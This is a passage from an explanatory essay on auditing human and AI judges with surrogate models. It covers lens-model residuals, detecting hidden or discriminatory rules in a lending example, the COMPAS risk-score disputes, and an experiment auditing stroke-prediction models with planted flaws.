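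In one study, judges seemed to beat their models, but the result depended on how the researcher had coded the cues. Libby asked 43 loan officers to predict which of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years, based on five financial ratios. The officers classified 74 percent of the firms correctly and their models 72 percent, and 77 percent of the officers beat their own models. Goldberg noticed that many of the ratios had very lopsided distributions, with a few extreme values, so he rescaled them and refitted the models. This time, 72 percent of the models beat their officers. Both analyses used the same judgments, so a judge may appear to know more than its surrogate only because the surrogate was poorly built.

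### The broken leg

Meehl described a case where a person should overrule a formula. Suppose a formula predicts whether someone will go to the cinema, and an observer learns that the person has just broken a leg. The formula has no cue for broken legs because they were too rare to appear in the data, but the observer knows that the prediction is now worthless.

Real broken legs are hard to recognize. According to CogSci Summaries, a website that summarizes research papers, Dawes and his co-authors grant that a clinician can beat the formula by spotting a rare fact, but report that clinicians left to themselves find "too many 'exceptions'" and would be more accurate overall if they kept to the formula.

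Suppose a formula makes the right decision about 70 percent of ordinary loan applicants, but in every 1,000 applicants it is wrong about ten whose files contain a decisive fact, such as a letter mentioning that the applicant has just lost her job. A loan officer who overrules it for those ten gains ten correct decisions. If she also overrules it for 90 ordinary applicants, she corrects 27 errors but spoils 63 good decisions, so she makes 26 fewer correct decisions overall than the formula would alone. On average, she does worse than the formula once she overrules it for more than 25 ordinary applicants.

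Most bootstrapping studies gave the judges little chance to find a "broken leg," a rare fact that should override the formula. Dawes points out that the comparisons he reviewed gave the person and the formula the same codable information, and most of the judgments in Kaufmann and Wittmann's collection came from written profiles. A judge who reads a whole file could do better against a formula than these studies suggest.

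### What carries over to AI judges

An AI system that reads free text can use information that its surrogate lacks. If the lender's system marks down an applicant because of a sentence about losing a job, the surrogate misses it and the case has a large negative residual. An arbitrary penalty would look the same, so the auditor has to read the file before deciding that the surrogate is an improvement on the system.

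The explanation from inconsistency applies only partly to AI judges. A deterministic program gives the same file the same score every time, so its residual is systematic and determined entirely by the input.

A surrogate can still beat a program that always gives the same file the same score. The condition for a gain contains C but no term for randomness, and a consistent quirk unrelated to repayment lowers accuracy just as random error does. If the lender's system were such a program and had a C of zero, its achievement would be 0.504 and its surrogate's 0.56. The penalty described earlier for living in a certain district could have this effect.

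Language models choose their wording partly at random, so they are somewhat inconsistent, as human judges are, but averaging repeated answers is a simpler remedy than using a surrogate. Averaging removes the random part of the residual and keeps the systematic part, including any real knowledge, whereas a surrogate discards both.

Suppose a language model scores the loan applications with the same G, R<sub>e</sub> and R<sub>s</sub> as the lender's system but a C of only 0.10, and half of its residual variance is random. A single answer has an achievement of 0.535, below the surrogate's 0.56. Averaging a great many answers raises the model's achievement to 0.563, about the same as the surrogate's. With a C of 0.30, averaging would raise the model's achievement from 0.597 to 0.628, compared with 0.56 for the surrogate.

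The nearest human parallel is Goldberg's averaged clinicians, who also did better than a model of themselves. But he averaged 29 different people, which cancels individual quirks as well as random error. Averaging repeated answers from one language model doesn't remove that model's quirks, because all the answers share them. Averaging several different AI systems would be closer to what Goldberg did, although systems trained on similar data may share quirks.

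All the judges in Kaufmann and Wittmann's 52 tasks were human, so their average gain of 0.07 is not an estimate for AI systems. An auditor with outcome data can measure the gain for the system she is auditing by comparing the surrogate on held-out cases with a single answer from the system, the average of many answers, and a formula that weights the cues equally. If equal weights predict outcomes as well as the surrogate does, the system's weights have added nothing. Without outcome data, she cannot tell whether replacing the system with the surrogate would improve or worsen the lender's decisions.

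## What the residual contains and how to audit it

In the lending example, the surrogate has an R² of 0.81, which leaves 19 percent of the variance in the system's scores in the residual. An auditor could find any of the following there.

| Content | Example | What gives it away |
|---|---|---|
| Random variation | The same file scores 61 on Monday and 58 on Tuesday | Scores change when the auditor resubmits a file |
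| Nonlinear use of coded cues | Scores drop sharply once debt passes 40 percent of income | A flexible model of the same cues predicts the residual |
| Information nobody coded | A covering letter mentions a firm job offer | The residual repeats, but no model of the cues predicts it |
| Coding error | The auditor entered a monthly income as a yearly one | The file and the auditor's spreadsheet disagree |
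| Real skill | Applicants with job offers do repay more | The residual correlates with the unpredicted part of repayment |
| A hidden or forbidden rule | Everyone from one district loses six points | Average residuals differ between groups, and scores move when the auditor edits the address |

These categories overlap. Both skill and a forbidden rule must work through either nonlinear use of the coded cues or information nobody coded. For example, a system that marks down everyone over 60 uses a coded cue nonlinearly if the auditor has recorded age, and uses uncoded information if she has not.

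Human judges also use cues nonlinearly. Slovic (1968), in *Analyzing the Expert Judge*, had two stockbrokers rate the growth potential of stocks from 11 factors. Both showed substantial "configural" processing, in which the effect of one factor depends on the values of others.

### A variance account

Two more measurements let the auditor divide the 19 percent. First, she submits several hundred applications twice, and the two sets of scores correlate at 0.95. Each score consists of a part that repeats and a random part. If the random parts are independent, the two runs share only the part that repeats, so their correlation, without squaring, estimates that part's share of the variance. This share is the *noise ceiling*, the highest R² that any model of the applications can have on single scores.

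Then she fits a flexible model, such as an ensemble of decision trees, using the same cues as the surrogate. The flexible model can represent thresholds and interactions, and its held-out R² is 0.88.

| Part of the scores | Calculation | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| Linear surrogate | – | 0.81 |
| Nonlinear use of coded cues | 0.88 − 0.81 | 0.07 |
| Uncoded information | 0.95 − 0.88 | 0.07 |
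| Noise | 1 − 0.95 | 0.05 |

If the scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, the residual's is 6.5 points. Its three parts have standard deviations of 4.0, 4.0 and 3.4 points, which add up to more than 6.5 because only variances add. So what the auditor failed to code moves a typical applicant's score about as much as the shape of the auditor's formula does.

This account assumes that the repeats are independent. A system that caches its answers or remembers earlier conversations will look more consistent than it is. The split between uncoded information and noise also depends on what the auditor holds fixed. If the order of the documents in a file affects the score, that effect counts as uncoded information when she always repeats the file in the same order, and as noise when she shuffles the documents. The 0.05 is an average, and some files may vary much more than others.

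The breakdown also assumes that the flexible model has found everything the cues can predict. With too little data it will fall short, and some nonlinear use of the cues will be counted as uncoded information. If a better model reached an R² of 0.91, the nonlinear share would be 0.10 and the uncoded share 0.04. Coding errors also make the two shares harder to separate, because the system responds to an applicant's real income while both models use the auditor's incorrect entry. All the figures must come from the same population of cases, since a narrower range of applicants would lower every R² and the repeat correlation.

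Even if all these assumptions hold, 0.07 is only a minimum for the contribution of uncoded information, because any part of it that the models can predict from the coded cues is counted under those cues. If people with job offers also tend to have higher incomes, part of the effect of the offers is already in the 0.81.

Repeated judgments are hard to get from human judges because an archive rarely contains the same case twice. Constructed cases make test-retest measurement possible (Brunswik Society, 2022), although a person may remember their earlier answer.

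### Completeness

An R² of 0.81 is hard to interpret without knowing what R² was possible. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, address this problem for economic models of behaviour. They define a model's *completeness* as

(error of a naive rule − error of the model) / (error of the naive rule − lowest achievable error)

The lowest achievable error is the error of the best possible prediction from the same features. In the lending example, the naive rule is to guess the average score, which has a squared error of 1.00 as a share of the variance. The surrogate's error is 0.19 and the flexible model's is 0.12, so the surrogate's completeness is 0.81/0.88, or 92 percent.

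Completeness can reverse the impression given by raw error. Cumulative Prospect Theory, a leading model of how people value gambles, was 95 percent complete in Fudenberg and colleagues' data despite a mean squared error of 67.38. The best model they tested of how people imitate random sequences was only 24 percent complete. Low completeness suggests looking for a better rule that uses the same features, while high completeness suggests looking for new features.

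Fudenberg and colleagues estimate the lowest achievable error with a lookup table, which predicts the average outcome for each distinct combination of features. This requires many observations of every combination. Few loan applicants share exactly the same income and debt, so the auditor has to use a flexible model instead. If that model is less accurate than the best possible one, she will overestimate the surrogate's completeness.

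The lowest achievable error used to calculate completeness includes error from uncoded information as well as noise, because neither can be predicted from the features. A secret penalty based on something the auditor didn't code, and unrelated to anything she did code, could therefore grow without changing the surrogate's completeness. She should also divide by the noise ceiling, which gives 0.81/0.95, or 85 percent. The gap between 85 and 92 percent is due to uncoded information.

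A model that can fit anything will be complete whatever the data are, so *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (2020) reports completeness together with restrictiveness, a measure of how much conceivable behaviour a model rules out. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) points out that theories with the same form and the same range of allowed parameters all get the same score if the score is based on the best-fitting parameters. If the lender says its system follows a published formula, the auditor should therefore score the published weights, because refitting them would test only whether some weighted sum of those cues works.

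### Testing the residual

The auditor should start by repeating judgments to learn how much there is to find in the residual. With 300 repeated applications, a correlation of 0.95 has a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.94 to 0.96, which is narrow enough for the account above. Averaging ten runs of the same file also reduces the standard deviation of the noise from 3.4 points to 1.1. For a deterministic program, two identical runs are enough to show that there is no noise to remove.

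She can then use the same cues to fit a flexible model to the residuals of the averaged scores. With the noise gone, the residual variance is about 0.14, and the model should predict half of it on held-out cases. A plot of the residuals against debt might show a sudden drop at 40 percent. She can refit the surrogate with that threshold added, which shrinks the residual and keeps the formula readable.

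Next she gives the flexible model information that the surrogate lacked, such as the applicant's district, the length of the covering letter or the day of submission. If the residual becomes more predictable, the system is responding to one of these or to something correlated with it. If the residual doesn't become more predictable, the uncoded information may be in the text of the letter, and she will have to read it.

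If she has repayment records, she can check for skill by correlating the residual with the criterion's residual, which gives C. Tan and colleagues use a similar correlation in their audits of risk scores to test for missing features. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023) tests more generally whether an expert's prediction carries any information about the outcome beyond the recorded features. The test needs no particular algorithm as a baseline, and the paper applies it to emergency-room physicians who use a risk score to help decide whether to hospitalize patients. If the physicians' departures from the score carry no further information about outcomes, their extra judgment is only noise for the purpose of prediction. The loan auditor could run a simple version by pairing applicants who have the same cues and checking whether the one with the higher score repaid more.

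Without a trial like the one assumed earlier, a test for skill covers only approved applicants, who may differ from the rejected ones in ways nobody recorded.

An auditor can compare residuals across groups without outcome data. The averaged residuals have a standard deviation of about 5.6 points, so the mean for 400 applicants from one district has a standard error of 0.28. A six-point penalty would be unmistakable, but an apparent penalty of half a point could easily be due to chance. If she compares 200 districts at the usual 5 percent level, she should expect about ten false alarms, so she should confirm any finding on applications she has not yet used.

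To begin the last test, she sorts the applications by residual and reads the files at both ends of the list, first checking for errors in her own coding. If several of the files with the lowest residuals mention a lost job, the connection is only a hypothesis, since anyone who reads 50 files in search of a pattern will find one. She can guard against a false pattern by asking a colleague to read the same files mixed with ordinary ones, without telling the colleague which are which.

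Then she edits one feature, deleting the sentence about the job, and submits each version 20 times. The difference between the two averages has a standard deviation of about 1.1 points from noise alone, so a rise of six points must come from the edit. As a control, she can delete a neutral sentence of similar length, in case the system just gives shorter letters higher scores. She can also insert the sentence about the job into letters that lack it. These experiments show that the sentence changes the scores of the files she tried, and a search of the archive will show how many other applicants' letters contain something similar.

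### Discrimination inside the surrogate

Auditors who look only at the residual can miss discrimination. Least squares leaves the residuals uncorrelated with every included cue, so if the surrogate includes sex, the weight on sex captures all of any penalty on women. Auditors who compared average residuals by sex on the fitting data would find no difference, however severe the discrimination. Unregularized logistic regression has the same property for yes-or-no decisions.

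Leaving sex out only partly solves this. Suppose the system takes eight points off women, half the applicants are women, and the auditor has coded years of work. Men average 12 years and women 8, with a standard deviation of 2 within each sex. The regression can partly reproduce the penalty by giving everyone an extra point per year of work. Because women average four fewer years, four points of the penalty end up in the predictions and four stay in the residuals.

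If the system is otherwise linear in the cues, the general rule is

gap in average residuals = full penalty × (1 − R²<sub>group</sub>)

where R²<sub>group</sub> measures how well a linear regression on all the cues predicts which group an applicant belongs to. In the example it is 0.50. If the auditor codes more cues and it rises to 0.90, only 0.8 of the eight points remain in the residuals. The extra cues make the surrogate more faithful and the discrimination harder to see.

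In *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024) show how one variable can absorb the effect of another. They trained a neural network to predict from mug shots which defendants judges would jail, then regressed its predictions on visible facial features. With sex, age and race in the regression, the predicted risk of detention was only 0.3 percentage points higher for Black defendants than for white ones, a difference that could be chance. When they added skin tone, the predicted risk was 4.4 points lower for defendants with the lightest skin than for those with the darkest, and the coefficient for Black defendants changed to −1.9 points. The race coefficient in the first regression had combined two opposing effects that nearly cancelled out, so an auditor who ran only that regression would have concluded that the predictions had little to do with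 race or skin tone.

The loan auditor therefore has to examine the surrogate as well as the residual. She should fit the surrogate with and without sex. In the example above, adding sex would give sex a weight of −8 and lower the weight on years of work by one point, which shows how much of the penalty that weight had absorbed. When the other cues predict sex very well, these weights become imprecise, and pairs of applications that differ only in sex are a better test.

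Neither regression would reveal a problem with a system that is not given an applicant's sex but adds two points for each year of work. Women would again score eight points lower on average, but the residual gap and the weight on sex would both be zero because the surrogate would describe the system correctly. To judge whether two points per year is justified, the auditor also needs to regress repayment on the same cues. If years of work hardly predict repayment, the system penalizes women for something that has little to do with credit risk.

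### Mining the residual for new variables

Researchers have also used residuals to find out what they forgot to measure. Psychologists were writing about this problem by 1974, when Hillel Einhorn published *Cue definition and residual judgment*, a paper cited in *A Meta-Analysis of Judgment Achievement as Defined by the Lens Model Equation*. Einhorn's title suggests that what ends up in the residual depends on how the researcher defines the cues.

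Large data sets make the search easier in one way and harder in another. Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, point out that the largest residuals in a big data set may be mostly noise. If g is the surrogate, f the true function and y the observed data, then

average (y − g)² = average (f − g)² + variance of the noise

As the number of cases grows, the largest noise values become more extreme, and flukes fill the top of the sorted list of residuals. Agrawal and colleagues therefore train a flexible model on the same data and study the differences between its predictions and the surrogate's, which they call *smoothed* residuals. These are a better guide than *raw* residuals once the flexible model's errors are small enough compared with the noise. Nobody can measure those errors directly, because the true function can't be observed,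 so the researchers switched to smoothed residuals when their flexible model, a neural network, began to predict better than the surrogate.

They tried this on 15.2 million choices from the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people decide whom a self-driving car should kill. In these dilemmas, an empty car either stays in its lane and hits one group of pedestrians or swerves and hits another. The surrogate was a logistic regression with 22 parameters: a value for each of 20 types of character, such as a girl, a female doctor or a dog, a penalty for the car swerving, and a penalty for pedestrians crossing illegally. The flexible model was a neural network with more than 3,000 parameters.

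The largest raw residual came from a dilemma in which a car heading for four people could swerve into a dog and three cats. According to the data, 99.4 percent of 649 participants let the four people die. The surrogate predicted 11.5 percent and the network 16.8 percent, and in 44 similar dilemmas the share who did so was between 11.3 and 25.5 percent. Agrawal and colleagues treat the result as noise, but a fault in how the responses were collected or recorded seems more likely. If 649 people had chosen independently and the network's 16.8 percent were right, chance would move the result by only a percentage point or two. The residual therefore probably belongs under coding error, though a theory built on it would have been wrong under either explanation.

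The largest smoothed residuals made more sense. They came from dilemmas in which a person was crossing illegally and an animal legally. Most participants saved the person, but the surrogate often predicted the opposite, because its penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally added up to more than the difference in value between person and animal. Agrawal and colleagues added a rule that favours humans over animals whatever the circumstances. They found a similar preference for the young and added rules for four more contrasts, such as male against female. Then they refitted the surrogate and repeated the process.

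| Model | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Original surrogate | 0.756 | 0.814 |
| With six group contrasts | 0.760 | 0.823 |
| With further contrasts | 0.764 | 0.825 |
| With two-way combinations | 0.764 | 0.829 |
| With three-way combinations | 0.768 | 0.830 |
| Neural network | 0.768 | 0.833 |
| Lookup table of answers to each dilemma | 0.804 | 0.890 |

Four rounds closed the accuracy gap between the surrogate and the network, which was only 1.2 percentage points to begin with. The lookup table in the last row is meant as an upper bound, but its accuracy is inflated because Agrawal and colleagues tested it on the same answers they used to build it. For example, it would perfectly predict the answer to any dilemma that only one person had answered.

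Better evidence comes from three preregistered experiments with new participants, which tested patterns from the later rounds. Once the surrogate included a rule favouring humans, it began to mispredict judgments about criminals. In the first experiment, when the choice was between a human and a dog, people saved criminals 11 to 28 percent less often than other humans, and all 18 comparisons were statistically significant. The second tested whether people excuse children who cross illegally, but less so when an adult is with them. Three of the four predicted differences appeared, and seven of the eight comparisons predicted to show no difference showed none. The third concerned crossings without a signal, where people seemed to give women and athletes the benefit of the doubt but not men or large people. All eight predictions held. The residuals had therefore led to real regularities, although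 adding these to the surrogate hardly changed its overall fit.

Smoothing has a serious drawback for an audit because the flexible model uses only the coded cues. The smoothed residuals therefore contain little except nonlinear uses of those cues. If the auditor has not coded the district and the cues do not predict it, smoothing will remove any penalty for living there along with the noise. With an AI system, she can avoid this by averaging repeated runs instead of smoothing.

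Ludwig and Mullainathan deliberately looked for uncoded information by studying what in a defendant's appearance influences judges who decide whether to jail people before trial. In their data from Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, judges detained 23.3 percent of defendants. They used 22,696 cases for training and 9,604 for validation, and left another 19,009 untouched until a journal had accepted the paper. The main findings also held on those cases.

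One model predicted the detention decisions from the charge, prior record, age and sex, and a neural network predicted them from the pixels of the mug shot. Together they reached an AUC of 0.780, and the network alone reached 0.625. Since 0.5 is chance, the face accounts for 0.125/0.280, or 45 percent, of the predictive signal. Measured by R², the share is 0.03/0.11, or 27 percent. Detention rates differed by 20.4 percentage points between the quarter of defendants with the highest face-based predictions and the quarter with the lowest. They differed by 4.8 points between people arrested for violent and nonviolent crimes.

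Known influences and other people's guesses about the judges' decisions together explained only 22.3 percent of the variation in the network's predictions. The known influences were demographic features, skin tone, and ratings of attractiveness, competence, dominance and trustworthiness. In a regression of the judges' decisions, controlling for these influences and the guesses lowered the coefficient on the network's predictions from 0.70 to 0.62.

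To find out what else the network had detected, Ludwig and Mullainathan generated pairs of artificial faces that were as alike as possible except in their predicted risk of detention. Online participants guessed which face in each pair had the higher risk, received feedback, and improved from slightly above chance to nearly 70 percent correct. When they then described the difference in their own words, many said that one face looked better groomed. A separate group rated real mug shots for grooming to check that it correlated with the network's predictions. The researchers then produced new pairs that differed in predicted risk but not in grooming, and participants named a second feature, a fuller or heavier face.

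Using outside participants matters because researchers who study the images themselves might see only their own ideas, which Ludwig and Mullainathan call the Rorschach test problem. Their two features also predicted the judges' decisions. Judges jailed the best-groomed quarter of defendants 5.5 percentage points less often than the worst-groomed quarter, and the heaviest-faced quarter 7 points less often than the thinnest-faced.

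The judges' use of the face might still be skill, if appearance helps predict rearrest. Ludwig and Mullainathan have rearrest data only for defendants whom the judges released, so they calculated what would have to be true of the jailed defendants for risk to explain the judges' use of the face. The mug-shot prediction would have to be nearly five times as strongly related to rearrest among the jailed defendants as among the released ones. They tentatively conclude that the judges were making errors.

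No judge ruled on the same case twice, so nobody knows how often the judges would repeat their decisions. The R² of 0.11 leaves 89% of the variance unexplained, and without repeat rulings nobody can tell how much of that is noise and how much reflects information missing from the data. Some of it must reflect missing information, including the police narrative of the arrest and what lawyers and relatives said in court, which the judges had.

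Ludwig and Mullainathan also leave open whether grooming and heaviness cause the decisions. In a laboratory experiment, participants who played the judge jailed people more often when the researchers had altered the mug shot to look thinner or less groomed, but these participants were not judges. An auditor can run this experiment on an AI judge directly by submitting the same case with both versions of the face.

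## Surrogate audits of risk scores in criminal justice and medicine

People who audit real scores usually have less access than the loan auditor, who can edit and resubmit files as often as she likes. The best-known case is COMPAS, a score that US courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will commit another crime. Its maker, Northpointe, computes it from a questionnaire and keeps the formula secret. Since 2016, several groups have fitted surrogates to the same public file of COMPAS scores and drawn conflicting conclusions about race.

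### ProPublica's regression

ProPublica, a news organization, built the file from two years of COMPAS scores, which it obtained from the sheriff's office in Broward County, Florida, through a public records request. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains that ProPublica's journalists matched the scores to criminal records by name and date of birth. The scores run from 1 to 10, and COMPAS labels 1 to 4 "low", 5 to 7 "medium" and 8 to 10 "high".

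For 6,172 defendants, ProPublica fitted a logistic regression that predicts whether the score was above "low". These are its main weights.

| Cue | Weight in log-odds |
|---|---|
| Constant | −1.526 |
| Under 25 | +1.308 |
| Over 45 | −1.356 |
| Each prior | +0.269 |
| Misdemeanor charge (not a felony) | −0.311 |
| Female | +0.221 |
| Black | +0.477 |
| Reoffended within two years | +0.686 |

The surrogate's constant corresponds to a white man aged 25 to 45 who faces a felony charge, has no priors and does not reoffend. The surrogate gives him a 17.9 percent chance of a medium or high score. A Black man who is otherwise the same has a 25.9 percent chance, which is 45 percent higher. ProPublica's statement that Black defendants were 45 percent more likely to receive a higher score comes from this comparison, but the figure holds only for that baseline. If both men have five priors, their chances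 are 45.5 and 57.3 percent, and the difference shrinks to 26 percent.

The last cue, whether the person later reoffended, is unusual in a surrogate model because COMPAS scored these people before anyone knew the outcome. ProPublica included it to allow for real differences in risk. Its positive weight means that, among people with the same values on the other cues, those who later reoffended tended to have received higher scores. This suggests that C in the lens model equation is positive, and that the scores reflected information about these defendants that ProPublica's other cues did not capture.

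ProPublica also compared errors by race, which requires no surrogate. Among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, 45 percent of Black defendants and 23 percent of white defendants had scores above "low". Among those who did reoffend, 28 percent of Black defendants and 48 percent of white defendants had low scores. Northpointe disputed the claim of bias using a different definition of fairness, and *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, a rejoinder on the federal courts' website, concludes that ProPublica failed to show that COMPAS is racially biased. Much of the debate since has been about which definition of fairness to use, which does not settle whether the weight of 0.477 reflects how COMPAS works.

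### Distill-and-Compare

In *Distill-and-Compare*, Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018) used the same file to fit two generalized additive models with the same people and cues. One model, the surrogate, predicts the COMPAS scores, and the other predicts whether each person reoffended. Each prediction is a sum of one curve per cue, so Tan and colleagues could subtract the outcome model's curve from the surrogate's for each cue, such as age. A positive difference at some age means that COMPAS rates people of that age as riskier than their outcomes justify. Two decision trees could not be compared this way because they have no matching parts to subtract.

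The subtraction makes sense only if the score rises steadily with the log-odds of the outcome. COMPAS met this condition, but a score that the Chicago police used to predict involvement in shootings did not. Actual risk hardly changed until that score reached about 350 and then rose steeply, so Tan and colleagues rescaled the score before fitting any models to it.

The first tests of the method used scores whose workings were partly known. One was a published formula for the chance that a person stopped by the New York police has a weapon. It gives three points for a suspicious object, one for the sight of criminal activity and one for a bulge in the clothing. Fitted to 126,457 stops with 40 recorded cues, the surrogate recovered the weights 3, 1 and 1 and gave the other cues zero weight. A harder test used Chicago data with 16 cues, of which the police said they used eight. The surrogate's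 curves for the other eight, including race and sex, were flat, even though all eight helped the outcome model predict shootings.

For COMPAS, the two models gave similar results for the number of priors and for ages 20 to 70. But the surrogate's risk estimates were higher for Black defendants, and lower for white defendants, than the outcomes warranted. They were also too high for women. The surrogate showed low risk at ages 18 and 19, but the outcome model did not. Only 3 percent of defendants were between 18 and 20. Tan and colleagues point out that the outcomes may themselves reflect discrimination against Black people.

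All of this assumes the file contains the cues that matter, and Tan and colleagues devised a test of that assumption. Suppose COMPAS uses a cue that is missing from the file and helps predict reoffending. The surrogate and the outcome model will both lack that cue, so they will tend to be wrong about the same people. The test therefore measures the correlation between their errors.

| Score | 95% confidence interval for the correlation |
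|---|---|
| COMPAS | 0.10 to 0.13 |
| Lending Club loan grades | 0.00 to 0.03 |
| New York weapon formula | 0.00 to 0.01 |
| Chicago police | 0.00 to 0.01 |

Only COMPAS shows a clear correlation, so ProPublica's file probably lacks something important. The test is similar to C and, like C, cannot detect missing cues that do not predict the outcome. It may also give false positives. The paper's notation suggests that it uses the sizes of the errors and ignores their signs, and sizes can correlate simply because some people are hard for any model to predict.

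The fidelity figures are better evidence. Tan and colleagues measured fidelity by the root mean squared error (RMSE), roughly the size of a typical residual. No surrogate got below 2.00 points on the ten-point scale. If the scores were spread evenly from 1 to 10, their variance would be 8.25, and an RMSE of 2.00 would mean an R² of only 0.52. A random forest, which can represent almost any use of the cues, did no better (2.02), and neither did the kernel models in *Partial Order in Chaos* (2021), at 2.11 and 2.12. Adding 3,000 people lowered the RMSE only from 2.0 to 1.98, and cutting the training set to 1,000 raised it only to 2.1.

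COMPAS is a computer program, so its scores should contain no random variation apart from typing errors. Flexible models predict the scores almost no better than simple models that use the same cues. Roughly half the variance in the scores therefore comes from information that ProPublica did not have or from mistakes in the records.

### Subtracting the effect of age

Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, used Northpointe's documentation to count the questionnaire items behind each part of the general COMPAS score. Apart from age, the score depends on 26 items. The public data include the four about criminal involvement but none of the 22 about work, education and drug use.

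Rudin and colleagues therefore object to every regression on ProPublica's cues, including Tan's. If age is correlated with the answers to the missing questions, the curve for age will absorb part of their effect, just as the loan auditor's weight on credit history absorbed the effect of age. They tried to find the effect of age without the missing answers.

According to the documentation, a COMPAS score is a sum in which only age and age at first arrest can lower the total. Everything else, such as a history of violence or drug use, can only raise it. Someone with no other risk factor whose first arrest is the current one should therefore have the lowest possible score for their age. If the file contains such a person at nearly every age, the lower edge of a plot of scores against age shows the effect of age with everything else at zero. Answers missing from the file cannot distort this edge,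 because they add nothing to the scores of the people on it. Rudin and colleagues could confirm that the file has people of most ages with no criminal history, but they could not check the answers about work, education and drugs.

The documentation describes the effect of age as a straight line, but the edge is curved. The unrounded general score falls by 0.056 points a year up to age 33, by 0.033 a year until about 50, and by 0.021 a year after that. The score for violent crime falls by 0.205 a year up to age 22 and much more slowly after that. About 100 people determine each curve.

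The two methods give conflicting results for teenagers. On the edge of the plot, the youngest people have the highest scores, while Tan's surrogate gave 18- and 19-year-olds low ones. Both results could be correct, because they describe different things. If teenagers have had less time to acquire a history of drug use or unemployment, their unrecorded answers will lower their average score even though the age term is at its highest. A reader who took Tan's curve for the COMPAS formula would then wrongly conclude that being 18 lowers the score.

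Rudin and colleagues next subtracted the age curve from each person's general score and tried to predict the remainder from criminal history, with and without race as an input. The table gives the RMSE of each attempt.

| Model | RMSE without race | RMSE with race | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 0.573 | 0.562 | 1.9% |
| Random forest | 0.533 | 0.524 | 1.7% |
| Boosted trees | 0.521 | 0.506 | 2.9% |
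| Support vector machine | 0.524 | 0.514 | 1.9% |

Adding race improves the predictions very little, and the results for the violence score are similar. Rudin and colleagues conclude that COMPAS has "at most weak dependence on race" after accounting for age and criminal history.

They also explain how ProPublica could have found a large weight on race anyway. ProPublica put everyone from 25 to 45 in a single age band, but on the fitted curve the general score falls by 0.87 points across that band. If Black defendants within the band are younger on average than white defendants, the weight on race will pick up some of the effect of being younger. (In a preprint of the same title, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) had written that ProPublica assumed a straight line for age. Even critics of a surrogate, with its code in front of them, can get its form wrong.)

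Rudin and colleagues quote Northpointe's reply in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (2020). The company called the formula in its guide "clearly informal" and added that variable transformations were beyond the guide's scope, which sounds like an admission that the age term is curved. It also said that COMPAS counts arrests, whereas Rudin and colleagues had counted charges. When they redid the analysis with arrests, the plot of the remainder against criminal history had a somewhat clearer lower edge. They had originally called the dependence on criminal history weak, but some of that apparent weakness probably came from their own coding error rather than from COMPAS.

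Rudin and colleagues also read the files of people with extreme scores. One man's record shows 22 arrests and 40 charges, including robbery with a deadly weapon, yet his score for violence was 1, the lowest possible. According to the documentation, missing answers can only add to a score, so they cannot explain one that looks too low. Rudin and colleagues suspect that someone entered his data wrongly or left some out. Their argument is reasonable, but it relies on documentation that Northpointe calls informal.

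Glenn Rodríguez was denied parole after a miscalculated COMPAS score. He later found the error on his form but could not get the decision changed, because without the formula he could not show that the error had affected his score.

### Which inferences survive

ProPublica's regression is accurate as a description of the scores. Black defendants in Broward County tended to score higher than white defendants with the same recorded cues, and Rudin and colleagues found a large, statistically significant weight on race when they repeated the analysis. The size of the gap depends on how the analyst codes age.

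The regression does not accurately describe the COMPAS formula. The documented formula has no term for race, and the 22 items missing from the file include questions whose answers may well differ by race, such as how hard it is to find a job above minimum wage. A racial gap that arises this way might still be unjust, but nobody can trace it using a file that omits those answers.

The evidence also does not establish that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race, because a rough calculation gives a racial gap in scores that is not obviously small. Adding race to the linear model lowers the squared error from 0.328 to 0.316, a difference of about 0.0125. About half the defendants in ProPublica's sample were Black. When two groups are equal in size and the other cues do not predict group membership, a gap of d points between them accounts for d²/4 of the variance. Setting d²/4 equal to 0.0125 gives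 a gap of 0.22 points, which on the fitted age curve equals the effect of being four years younger for anyone under 33. The gap is larger if the other cues partly predict race.

*All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018), by Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, handles the question better by considering a whole class of surrogates. It keeps every model that predicts COMPAS scores nearly as well as the best one, and measures how much each relies on race and sex. Reliance is the model's error after shuffling those cues among people, divided by its error before, so a value of 1 means no reliance. Across these surrogates, reliance on race and sex ranged from 1.00 to 1.56, while reliance on age and criminal record went as high as 3.61. The data therefore fit both a COMPAS that ignores race and sex and one that gives them a modest role.

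The curved effect of age and the missing cues are the best-supported findings in the dispute. Findings about reoffending are less secure because Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found an important mistake in the files that ProPublica built to study reoffending within two years. This mistake affects Tan's outcome model and ProPublica's comparison of errors more directly than it affects a surrogate fitted only to the scores.

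Outsiders are unlikely to settle the question of race by running more regressions on the Broward County data. They would need the questionnaire answers, or permission to run the program on altered answers.

### Stroke models with planted flaws

Nobody outside Northpointe can check whether the COMPAS audits are correct. In the experiment reported in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, Liu and Yang (2026) knew the right answers because they had planted the faults themselves. They also let the auditor query each model, which the COMPAS researchers could not do.

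Liu and Yang used data from the International Stroke Trial, which enrolled 19,435 patients in 36 countries in the 1990s and recorded 25 cues for each, such as age, blood pressure and level of consciousness. They trained models on the 11,749 patients who joined up to March 1995 and set aside the 7,686 who joined later. For each of two outcomes (death within six months, and death or dependency at six months), they trained a logistic regression, a generalized additive model with pairwise terms, an ensemble of boosted trees and a neural network. All eight models had an AUC of about 0.79. Liu and Yang then made three copies of each model and planted one flaw in every copy, which gave them 24 flawed models and eight clean ones.

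| Flaw | What Liu and Yang did | One example |
|---|---|---|
| Under-predicted subgroup | Subtracted 1 from the log-odds of patients who met two or three conditions | Women who had lost half their field of vision |
| Reversed risk factor | Turned the effect of a known risk factor into its opposite | Older patients are less likely to die |
| Implausible step | Added 1 to the log-odds, or subtracted 1, above an arbitrary cut-off | Risk jumps when blood pressure passes 159 |

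Subtracting 1 from the log-odds turns a 50 percent risk into 27 percent, so these are serious errors.

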